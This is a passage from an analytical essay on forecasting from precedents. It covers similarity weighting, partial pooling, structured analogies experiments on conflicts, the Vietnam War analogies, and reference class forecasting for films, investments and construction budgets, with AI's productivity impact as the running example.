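Platzer and colleagues showed mathematically that the distance to the *k*-th closest case grows roughly in proportion to k^(1/d), where *d* is the effective number of dimensions. With two dimensions, the thirtieth-closest case is on average about six times as far from the target as the closest. With twenty, it is only about a fifth farther. If many independent features matter, then, the closest case is barely a better match than the thirtieth, and relying on it alone gives up the benefits of averaging for little gain in similarity. Someone who relies on a single close analogy therefore has to believe that a few features largely determine the outcome and that the chosen precedent shares them. The electrification forecaster believes that the need to reorganise factories and offices is such a feature.

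Even when cases are matched on a simple description, the closest ones can turn out differently. In autumn 2014, forecasters at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were watching for El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on the agency's climate site, picked the six years since 1950 whose sea temperatures in one region had behaved most like that year's. Three of them developed an El Niño of at least moderate strength and three did not. The six outcomes varied somewhat less than those of randomly chosen years, but a forecast based on them was still more uncertain than those from the best physical and statistical models. According to the post, forecasters had largely abandoned analogue systems over the previous two decades for this reason.

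Forecasters still use the method where they can describe the weather with fewer features or search much larger libraries, and they now usually average a few tens of analogues. Some also use data to determine which features should count. *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* compares three ways of measuring closeness: over the whole globe, over the target region only, or with weights that a program learns for each location. In *AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025), the program also learns the weights, then picks the closest states and averages what happened next. Climate simulations can supply the large library of cases needed to learn such weights, but nobody has a comparable library of technological revolutions.

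### Weighting cases by similarity

A nearest-neighbour average counts the tenth case fully and the eleventh not at all. *Similarity weighting* removes this sharp cut-off by giving every case some weight, and closer cases more. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, introduced it with a physician who has to state the chances of each outcome of a treatment. She has plenty of records, but few or none from patients exactly like the one in front of her. Their formula for the probability of an outcome is:

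probability = total similarity of past cases with that outcome ÷ total similarity of all past cases

If every case gets the same weight, the result is the ordinary base rate. If only identical cases get any weight, the result is the frequency in the narrowest possible class. Other weights give a result in between.

The formula lets us compare the two productivity forecasters on one scale. Of the 200 technologies in the invented count, four brought a surge, and electric power was one of them. With equal weights, the probability of a surge is 4/200, or 2 percent. If electric power counts for 50 times as much as each of the others, the probability is (50 + 3)/(50 + 199), or about 21 percent. To reach the first forecaster's 90 percent, electric power has to count for about 1,760 times as much as each other technology. The forecaster may have good causal reasons for 90 percent that don't depend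 on these weights, but anyone who defends that figure by similarity alone is making a very strong claim about how little we can learn from the other 199 cases.

Heavy weights also bring back the variance that averaging was meant to remove. With a weight of 50 on electric power, the weighted average of the 200 cases has the same variance as an average of about 23 equally weighted cases. With a weight of 1,760, the equivalent number of cases falls to a little more than one.

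Billot and colleagues derived their formula from two main conditions. The order of the cases in the records must not matter, and if two sets of records each lead to a forecast, the combined records must lead to a forecast between the two. Both conditions are reasonable for the physician, but Billot and colleagues listed two situations in which the second fails. The forecaster may still be learning from the records which similarities matter, so merging the sets can change the weight of every case. Or the forecaster may mix counting with deduction, for example by estimating how biased a coin is and then calculating the chances for several future tosses.

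They also warned against using the formula on very small sets of records. With a single case, it assigns a probability of 100 percent to whatever happened in that case, which they called "quite extreme". The conditions guarantee that some measure of similarity exists but don't show which one to use. In their view, the forecaster should estimate the measure from past data. Lovallo and his colleagues have applied similarity weights to film revenues, where there are many past cases.

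### Do people notice that cases are correlated?

Similarity weights depend on how much each case resembles the target, not on how much the cases resemble one another. Ten technologies that spread in the same boom count as ten cases, although they may provide little more evidence than two or three. A forecaster has to correct for this separately, so it matters whether people notice correlation between cases without help.

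Studies of investors suggest that they often ignore correlations between assets. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (Radoc, Sugden and Turocy, 2018) reviews several. In one, people who had information about how assets moved together still judged each asset separately and split their money evenly. In another, participants knew about the correlations but ignored them when choosing a portfolio. They did much better once the experimenters raised the stakes substantially.

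Radoc and colleagues suspected that such neglect might come from reasoning by cases, as described in a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In that theory, a person judges an action by recalling what happened when they took it before, multiplying the value of each result by how similar that situation was to the current one, and adding up the products. Someone who reasons this way never recalls the results of other actions, so they never use a correlation between the results of different actions.

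To test the idea, they showed 226 people a blue and a yellow game board, each with 100 closed boxes. Each board was equally likely to have 10 or 30 winning boxes, worth £20 each. Each person saw five boxes opened on each board and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell one play on one of the boards. For one group, the two boards were independent. For another, they had the same winning boxes, so a win on yellow was as encouraging about blue as a win on blue itself. For the third group, one board always had 30 winning boxes and the other 10, so a win on yellow was bad news about blue. The screen reminded people of the connection throughout the sampling.

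If people reasoned by cases, they would give extra weight to wins on the board they were pricing. Radoc and colleagues found no significant sign of this. When the boards matched, prices rose with the total number of wins on both. When the boards were opposites, prices showed no relation to the wins people had seen. People who had seen two wins on their own board and none on the other asked for a median of £5.00, although a play was worth £5.78 on average. People who had seen the reverse asked for a median of £6.00, although a play was worth £2.23 on average. Yet when the same participants rated their chances of winning on a scale from very low to very high, the ratings moved in the right direction in all three groups. Radoc and colleagues guessed that people could not keep enough in mind to work out a price while allowing for a negative correlation.

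This is mildly encouraging about people's ability to use correlation, but there were only 2 to 15 people for each pattern of wins, so the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. The task also differs from forecasting. The experimenters told people exactly how the boards were related, but forecasters are not told how strongly the histories of 25 technologies depend on one another. Correlation between the boards also made the second board's results more useful, whereas correlation between precedents makes each additional one less useful, so the experiment did not test whether people discount redundant precedents enough.

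### Partial pooling and the five-step correction

Another way to use both close and distant cases is to start from the average of the broad class and move part of the way towards the close cases. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It works well when the broad class divides into groups, the target belongs to one of them, and that group has only a few past cases. The weight on the group's own average is:

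w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here *n* is the number of past cases in the target's group, σ is the spread of cases within a group, and τ is the spread of the groups' true averages around the overall average. The weight is larger when the groups differ more (large τ) or when the target's group has many cases (large *n*). It is smaller when cases within a group vary widely (large σ), because a single case is then more likely to be unrepresentative.

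Suppose textbook projects take 100 months on average, σ is 20 months and τ is 15. The only earlier project for the same ministry took 150 months. Its weight is 225/(225 + 400), or 0.36, so the forecast is 100 + 0.36 × 50 = 118 months. With four such projects averaging 150 months, the weight would be 0.69 and the forecast about 135. With only one, the expected squared error is 400 if the forecaster relies on that project alone, 225 if they use the overall average, and 144 if they combine the two. This is a good reason to combine a close precedent with a broad class rather than choose between them.

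Partial pooling requires estimating τ from several groups. It also assumes that the target's group differs from the others about as much as they differ among themselves. If AI differs from past technologies far more than those technologies differ from each other, the estimate of τ will be too small, and the method will pull the forecast too close to the overall average.

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure for correcting an expert's forecast uses the same idea, with the expert's own estimate in place of the close cases. Its five steps are:

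1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, including the average.
3. Have the expert make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, keeping only the fraction *r* of the distance between them.

Their example is an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when comparable books sell 4,000 on average. To judge *r*, the editor estimates how often she would correctly pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts. If the answer is 80 percent, *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The forecast would be the class average if her estimates were worthless (*r* = 0) and her own estimate if they were perfect (*r* = 1).

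The rule corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it does not remove optimism that all the estimates share. The thesis students in Buehler's first study predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77 between predictions and results. For a student who predicted 33.9 days, step five gives a forecast of 55.5 − 0.77 × 21.6, or about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. To remove the optimism, one has to compare the student's prediction with other students' predictions instead of their results. This student's prediction was average, so the forecast should be the average result, 55.5 days. That comparison requires a record of past predictions as well as outcomes, which would also supply *r*. An expert forecasting something for the first time has no such record and has to guess both the average prediction and *r*.

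### Letting data choose the class

Someone has to decide which groups or features to use in all of these methods. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) argued that statistics can help with that choice too. He imagined a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her risk without the spill look low. The defence points out that she smokes, which makes that risk look higher.

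Cheng compared choosing between such classes to fitting a curve through points on a graph, such as students' grades plotted against their hours of study. A class that is too broad is like a straight line, which may miss a real bend in the data. One that is too narrow is like a very flexible curve, which passes so close to every point that it fits chance variation in the sample and predicts new students badly. Statisticians have formulas, called *model selection criteria*, that balance closeness of fit against complexity, and Cheng proposed using them to compare reference classes.

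One of these, the Akaike information criterion, equals twice the number of quantities fitted to the data, minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. For the 100 invented textbook teams, of which 40 gave up, using a single failure rate gives a score of 136.6. Dividing the teams by whether the leader is left-handed gives 138.6, because the second rate adds complexity without improving the fit. Dividing them into ministry teams, of which 60 percent gave up, and publishers' teams, of which 20 percent did, gives 121.3. By this criterion, dividing by employer is better than using one class and dividing by handedness is worse, and nobody has to judge which division seems more relevant.

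Cheng acknowledged the main limit of his proposal. The criteria can rank the classes that people put forward, but nobody knows how to find the best possible class. He thought ranking was enough for a court, which only has to decide whether the plaintiff's class or the defendant's is better. People who forecast AI don't have a fixed set of classes to compare, since anyone can propose another at any time.

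In his reply to Cheng, Franklin accepted that the approach was workable but questioned whether simplicity is what makes a model predict well. Some successful methods fit very complicated curves but keep them smooth by averaging nearby points.

*Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that the criteria no longer protect against overfitting when people design a model after seeing the data, or when they include many candidates without a positive reason for each. Anyone choosing a class for AI today already knows how electric power, nuclear energy and the fax machine turned out. A class assembled with those outcomes in mind can score very well and still predict badly.

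Disagreements between models are easier to resolve when there are many cases to check. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes what to do when two models fit the records equally well but disagree about many people, such as which hospital patients will need readmission. The statistician collects the patients on whom the models disagree and checks what happened to them. Those patients form a new reference class, and at least one model must be wrong about it on average, so the statistician can correct that model and repeat the comparison. Two forecasters who disagree about AI's effect on productivity can't use this method because they have only one case to check.

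## Experiments on predicting conflicts from past conflicts

A strike or a takeover bid is usually over within months, so researchers can collect forecasts about several of them and count how many were right. Kesten Green of Monash University in Australia and Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested forecasts based on precedents this way. They suspected that experts left to themselves find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing Eastport with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

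Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a procedure intended to make experts search more widely and compare more carefully. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with a list of possible outcomes. Unbiased experts, or experts with opposing biases, check it.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five of them.
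3. Each expert describes as many precedents as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each precedent's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and marks which of the target's possible outcomes is closest to what happened in the precedent.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the precedent that the expert had rated most similar. If two tied, they took the outcome with the most support from that expert's precedents.

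The expert supplies the cases and the ratings, and the forecast comes from applying the rule to them, because Green and Armstrong thought that experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably.

In one completed questionnaire, an expert with more than 20 years' experience of managing conflicts considered a telephone company's hostile bid for a smaller one. The expert listed three precedents: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome "succeeds at about the price offered", so that was the forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) identifies the real companies as Alltel and CenturyTel. The forecast was wrong, because they agreed on a sale of the mobile phone business only. The expert had matched that outcome to the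 facility merger, the precedent with the lowest rating.

### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong used eight real conflicts, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, a demand by American football players for 55 percent of gross revenues, and an occupation of a gallery by Dutch artists who wanted government support. They changed names and other details in the descriptions where experts might have known the result, and discarded eight responses from people who recognised a conflict anyway. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 28 percent of the time.

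The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. Its last two columns cover methods that Green tried on the same conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Experts, unaided | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Role play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 18 | 57 | 29 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
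| Factory investment | 33 | 36 | 38 | 22 | 59 |
| Supermarket deal | 33 | 38 | 50 | 23 | 75 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 50 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 31 | 62 |

Experts who used only their judgment barely beat chance, and they were no more accurate when they were confident. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), their high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence ones 41 percent.

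Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the choice of method made no difference, the gap in each conflict would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2⁸, or 256, equally likely patterns. Only 11 of these produce an average gap at least as large as the one observed, a probability of about 4 percent. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction raises it to about 9 percent. The improvement is probably real, but eight conflicts are too few to estimate its size precisely.

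Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. The structured analogies method took more work, and fewer experts replied when asked to use it, so those who did may have been unusually diligent. When experts were asked for analogies but could think of none, Green and Armstrong counted their forecasts, 44 in all, as unaided. This did not lower the unaided group's accuracy, because those 44 forecasts were right 34 percent of the time, slightly more often than the rest of the group's.

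### The closest precedent or an average?

The rule in step five uses a single close analogy. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that drew on all 210 precedents, for example by choosing the outcome with the most precedents behind it or the one with the highest total similarity. These were right 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rule that used the closest precedent.

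That modestly supports relying on the closest case. The experts supplied just over two precedents per forecast on average, and averaging two cases reduces variance far less than averaging 25. Nobody compared the closest precedent with the base rate in a large class of strikes or takeovers.

Listing more than one precedent seemed to help. Forecasts were right 56 percent of the time when experts listed two or more precedents and 38 percent when they listed only one, even though the rule normally used just one precedent per forecast. A longer list makes it more likely that the top-rated case is a close match. But experts who can list several cases may also know more about that kind of conflict.

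This second possibility is a problem for the study's most impressive figure. When experts listed at least two precedents and they or someone close to them had direct experience of the closest precedent, 60 percent of forecasts were correct. The abstract of the journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), includes this figure. It comes from 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Even if all 23 were independent, the margin of error would run from about 40 to 80 percent. Of the remaining 72 forecasts, 39 percent were correct.

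The experts Green and Armstrong found already had a second precedent and direct experience before the study, so the figure can't show that a typical expert would improve by searching harder. More experience by other measures also went with worse results. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer, and those who rated themselves highly experienced with similar conflicts did clearly worse than those who did not. Direct experience is also hard to find for some of the precedents people use for AI, since nobody alive ran a factory when electric motors replaced steam engines.

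The fixed rule has somewhat better support. After filling in the questionnaire, the experts also made forecasts, and 42 percent of these were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own precedents, the experts were right 25 percent of the time, and the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues took longer and made no difference to accuracy.

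### Role play

The most accurate method in the table, *simulated interaction*, used no precedents. Each student receives a role, such as the foreign minister of one country in the water dispute, the minister's military adviser, or the mediator from a neighbouring kingdom. The students act out the meeting, and the decision they reach is the forecast. Green found that 62 percent of 105 such forecasts were correct. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions, were right in 31 percent of 101 forecasts, the same rate as students who only read a description and gave their opinion. The most common simulation result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

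Few people would have predicted this result. Before hearing it, 77 people at talks on the subject, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers, gave a median guess of 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role play. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the comparison tests their judgment more than game theory itself.

Role play is an inside view, because the forecast is based on the particular parties and what they want. Its success therefore counts against any general claim that the outside view is better. The students who only gave an opinion also used the details of the case but scored 31 percent, so the advantage probably came from acting out the moves and countermoves, which are hard to work through in one's head. The method suits problems where a few known parties have to reach a decision. It's much less clear how to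 role-play a technology's effect on national productivity.

### Tests by other teams

Green and Armstrong invented structured analogies, so tests by other researchers matter. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety (*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, 2014). The experts were asked five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop (87 percent did).

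Twenty experts made forecasts using their unaided judgment. Another 20 used "semi-structured" analogies, which meant they listed and rated precedents but made the forecasts themselves. The average error was 95 percent of the true figure with unaided judgment and 87 percent with analogies, a relative improvement of 8.4 percent. Forecasts made with analogies were more accurate on three questions and less accurate on two. The experts recalled only about one precedent per scheme, and some recalled none.

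Group methods did much better. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their average error was 69 percent. Five others met in a restaurant, pooled their precedents and agreed on joint forecasts, with an average error of 43 percent. But all five were highly expert, and their individual forecasts before the discussion already had an average error of about 64 percent. With one small group and five questions, it's impossible to tell how much pooling precedents helped.

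In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a space mission to another planet. The only question anyone got wrong was how many of its objectives the mission would achieve. Using unaided judgment, 12 of 53 students (22.6 percent) chose the right one of five ranges, compared with 12 of 44 (27.3 percent) using semi-structured analogies. The same students did both exercises, two days apart, but some missed the second, so absences alone could explain the apparent gain. Groups that discussed their analogies were right 57 percent of the time, but they were answering the question for the third time.

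Neither team used Green and Armstrong's mechanical rule, which had outperformed the experts' own forecasts in the original study. Both teams listed testing the original design as future work. Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green in which structured analogies reduced error by 40 percent on average. This average comes from ten comparisons in only three studies and is almost twice the 21 percent reduction in the original experiment.

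### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Much of the case against relying on one precedent comes from history, and the Vietnam War is a common example. In July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to add 100,000 soldiers to the 75,000 already in South Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to argue that three precedents can explain the Johnson government's choices: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French army in 1954. Khong argued that leaders use such analogies to make decisions, rather than adding them afterwards to justify a policy, and that they often use them poorly.

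Officials at a White House meeting on 21 July brought up Korea, Munich and the French defeat in Vietnam, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting*. Henry Cabot Lodge, who favoured sending the troops, saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich". George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed sending them. He asked whether the enemy would avoid large battles as it had against the French, and he showed Johnson a chart linking casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Both sides used Korea in their arguments, and NYSEAN's teaching case *Americanizing The Vietnam War* has students explain why officials drew so many contradictory lessons from it.

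Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had compared the American and French positions in a memo, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), which covered politics, troop numbers and public opinion. France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war. The United States was helping a government that had asked for help, and 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. Bundy concluded that the two were "not fundamentally analogous".

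This was much like step four of structured analogies, and it misled him. The differences were real, but he had to judge which would affect the outcome, and American public support did not last. The United States withdrew in 1973, and the communists won two years later. Ball had warned in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965) that the United States would not prevail, and he also relied on a precedent. In an interview held by Columbia University, he said his concern came partly from working with the French at the time of Dien Bien Phu.

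Cases like this show how an analogy can mislead, but they can't show how often it happens, because historians choose them knowing how they ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders relied on a single precedent for each of 100 decisions, and 30 turned out badly. If historians write about 20 of the failures and 5 of the 70 successes, their readers will see a failure rate of 80 percent. Readers would see the same rate if 60 decisions had turned out badly and historians had written about 20 of those and 5 of the 40 successes. Measuring the error rate requires a list of decisions chosen without regard to their results. To blame the analogies, one also needs to know how other methods would have done on the same decisions. The decisions may just have been hard, as Green and Armstrong's conflicts were for unaided experts, who got 68 percent of them wrong.

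Hindsight also affects which precedent seems to have been obvious. Dien Bien Phu looks like the right comparison now because the Americans failed too. Part of Lodge's argument, that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war, still can't be scored because the United States went in and nobody observed the alternative.

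## Evidence from investments, films and construction projects

Wars and strikes vary greatly, but businesses make the same kinds of decision repeatedly and measure the results in money. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts based on a few analogies with forecasts based on a large class. Nobody had made this comparison for the conflicts in Green and Armstrong's study.

Executives who reason from precedents often use very few. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio said he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue and had never used more than two.

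In their 2012 study, Lovallo and colleagues compared methods that differ in how many cases the forecaster uses and how much weight each case gets. Hopkins (2018), in *Michael Mauboussin*, a summary of a paper by the investment strategist of that name, sets out their scheme:

| Method | Past cases | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single analogy | One, usually from memory | All on that case |
| Case-based decision making | A few | More on similar cases |
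| Reference class forecasting | Many | Equal |
| Similarity-based forecasting | Many | More on similar cases |

Historically, about two thirds of takeovers failed to create value for the buyer. A company considering a takeover would start from that rate if it used reference class forecasting. But buyers did better when they paid a small premium, used cash instead of shares, and bought a business that fitted easily into their own. Similarity-based forecasting would keep all the past deals and give more weight to those that resembled the proposed one in such respects.

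### Private-equity returns

The first of the two tests involved private-equity investors, who buy companies hoping to sell them later at a profit. Lovallo and colleagues found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the investor already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which a group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps and milestones needed to reach its targets. The median forecast was about 50 percent. The group then filled in a table of similar investments, listing their average returns and how its own deal compared in quality, and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones.

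McKinsey Quarterly calls the outside view more accurate here but doesn't give the investment's eventual return, and some deals do earn twice the average. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* describes investors who promptly lowered their forecasts once they learned how far these exceeded the returns on comparable deals. Only the eventual returns can show whether the lower forecasts were more accurate.

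The 2012 result also has two possible explanations. A reference class contains more cases than an investor's few analogies, which reduces variance. It may also contain a larger share of failures, because people may remember their successes more easily. If the second explanation is the main one, a single precedent that someone else picked for its similarity could be a better guide than several familiar ones.

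A larger class doesn't prevent people from choosing cases to suit their argument either. Investors often judge a share price by comparing the company with similar ones. According to Hopkins, researchers found that analysts who wanted to argue that a share was cheap picked highly valued companies for the comparison.

### Film revenues

The second test concerned the decision to finance a film. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) wrote in *Deciding How to Decide* that films opening in at least 600 theaters cost an average of $70 million to produce, and that only three or four films in ten broke even or earned a profit. Studios usually decided by intuition, supplemented by a regression (a formula, fitted to past films, that predicts revenue from measurable features).

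Lovallo and Clarke forecast the revenues of 19 widely released films. In online surveys, ordinary moviegoers read a brief summary of each film's plot, stars and other notable features, then rated how similar the film was to earlier ones. Each forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by these similarity ratings.

Suppose a new film is rated 8 for similarity to a film that earned $200 million, 4 for similarity to one that earned $60 million and 2 for similarity to one that earned $20 million (the numbers are invented). Weighting each film's earnings by its similarity rating gives a forecast of (8 × 200 + 4 × 60 + 2 × 20)/14, or about $134 million. Using only the closest film would give $200 million, and a plain average of the three would give about $93 million.

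On average, the forecasts were "twice as accurate" as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The moviegoers only judged similarity, which required no knowledge of the film business. A formula then turned their judgments into a forecast, much as in structured analogies.

This is impressive, but 19 films is a small sample, and Courtney and colleagues don't say which measure of error they used. It's also unclear which part of the method accounts for the result. The forecasts used the revenues of past films, weighted them by similarity, and pooled many people's judgments. Comparing the forecasts with those of experts and regressions doesn't separate these effects. That would also require a comparison with a plain average of the same past films' revenues.

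Similarity can also be measured without human ratings. *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) describes a method that calculates the distance between film scripts from their text and bases its forecast on the revenues of films with similar scripts. A studio can use it before choosing the director or actors. The paper reports a mean squared error 29 percent lower than that of benchmark methods, which makes the typical error about 16 percent smaller.

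*Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* takes a similar approach to company profits. The method matches a firm's recent earnings to the earnings histories of firms in earlier years, then forecasts the median of what those firms earned next. The researchers chose the number of matches and the length of the histories using only data from 1979 to 1995, to avoid tuning the method to the years on which they tested it. Its forecasts were more accurate than both those of popular regression models and the assumption that earnings would stay the same.

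### Budgeting for a motorway

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a routine for construction budgets. Britain's Department for Transport published it in August 2004, and from then on local authorities had to use it when they applied for transport funding. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. *Choose the class.* It has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. The category covered motorways, local roads, bus lanes and bicycle paths, because statistical tests and other analyses suggested that they had similar risks of going over budget.
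2. *Build the distribution of overruns.* For each project, compare the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. Of the road projects, 40 percent overran by no more than 10 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent.
3. *Set the uplift.* Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable, then add the percentage that would have kept that share of past projects within budget.

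Suppose engineers estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. If the funder accepts a 50 percent risk of an overrun, the uplift is 15 percent and the budget is £115 million. For a 20 percent risk, which the department typically accepted for large local projects, the budget is £132 million, and for a 10 percent risk it is £145 million.

The calculation still uses the engineers' estimate, and the reference class shows how far past estimates of this kind were from the final cost. The method therefore combines the inside view with the outside view.

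*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, applies the same steps to 274 hydroelectric projects. The uplifts differ considerably by type of project:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
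| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Hydroelectric | 34% | 104% |

An early use of the British figures was in a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a cost of about £320 million, made up of a £255 million base cost and £64 million for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for a 50 percent risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20 percent risk. They thought even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts came from projects that had reached the decision to build and the tram line was at an earlier stage. Flyvbjerg concluded that the Scottish Parliament had received a more reliable estimate, but he wrote before the final cost was known.

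He also advised investors with many projects to use the uplift for a 50 percent risk, since savings on some projects could pay for overruns on others. That is poor advice when a few projects overrun by far more than the rest. Half of the hydroelectric projects overran by 34 percent or less, but the average overrun was 96 percent, so the worst fifth must have cost, on average, more than three times their budgets. If an agency estimates $1 billion for each of many dams and sets aside $1.34 billion for each, it should expect to spend an average of about $1.96 billion per dam. The Muskrat Falls report repeats this advice, although it also recommends using the average to judge whether a project is worth building.

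The report's choice of reference class is debatable too. Overruns were smaller on average in Canada, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the report used projects from every country. Yet the difference could be real even if there are too few Canadian dams to confirm it. Partial pooling would have moved the forecast part of the way towards the Canadian average.

### Tests on finished projects

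None of this shows that reference class forecasting is more accurate than other methods. Flyvbjerg had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts, none of which used it. He cited experiments by Kahneman and others as evidence that it worked, but forecasting one's own homework, as people did in those experiments, is quite different from forecasting the cost of a railway.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compares reference class forecasting with the most common traditional methods, using data from real projects. One was Monte Carlo simulation, in which planners estimate a range for each uncertain part of the project and a computer draws from these ranges many times to get a distribution of totals. Another was earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date by comparing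 the work done and the money spent so far with the plan. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

Reference class forecasting likely did better than simulation because simulation can't correct input ranges that are too optimistic. The result for earned value management is more surprising, because that method uses the project's own progress, which a forecast made at the start can't include.

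Flyvbjerg's first step leaves open how narrow the class should be. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, studied this with 52 real projects. They used interviews with 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy to find out which properties make projects similar, and selected the best six. They then formed classes using between one and six of these properties and measured how much the forecasts improved, in percentage points:

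| Properties used to form the class | Improvement in time forecasts | Improvement in cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Matching projects on more properties improved the forecasts up to five properties, but adding a sixth made them slightly worse. One would expect this pattern if a closer match reduces bias until too few projects remain. The classes may have become very small. If each property had only two possible values, five properties would give 32 possible classes, with fewer than two projects per class on average. These results are some evidence for relying on a few close precedents, at least when managers have already identified which properties matter.

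With only 52 projects, the drop from five properties to six could easily be due to chance. The journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), reported that using more properties increased accuracy but made the results less reliable, because the classes shrank.

The improvements are also modest compared with some claims for the method. McKinsey Quarterly cites research in which using the correct reference class reduced estimation errors by 70 percent. The figures may not measure the same thing, and a forecaster can't count on having the correct class before the outcome is known.

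When Servranckx and colleagues added a margin for the spread of errors within each class, the forecasts were worse than the original estimates for every number of properties, by about 2 to 9 points. They suspected that the margin made the forecasts too pessimistic. An uplift for a 20 percent risk has the same drawback when used as a prediction, because it is meant to be too high four times out of five. It protects the funder against running out of money, but the most accurate single forecast would use a smaller uplift.

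### Why the method suits construction

Construction has many finished projects to learn from. The Muskrat Falls report recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 projects, and the reference classes for roads and dams were several times larger. But *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes getting valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of reference class forecasting.

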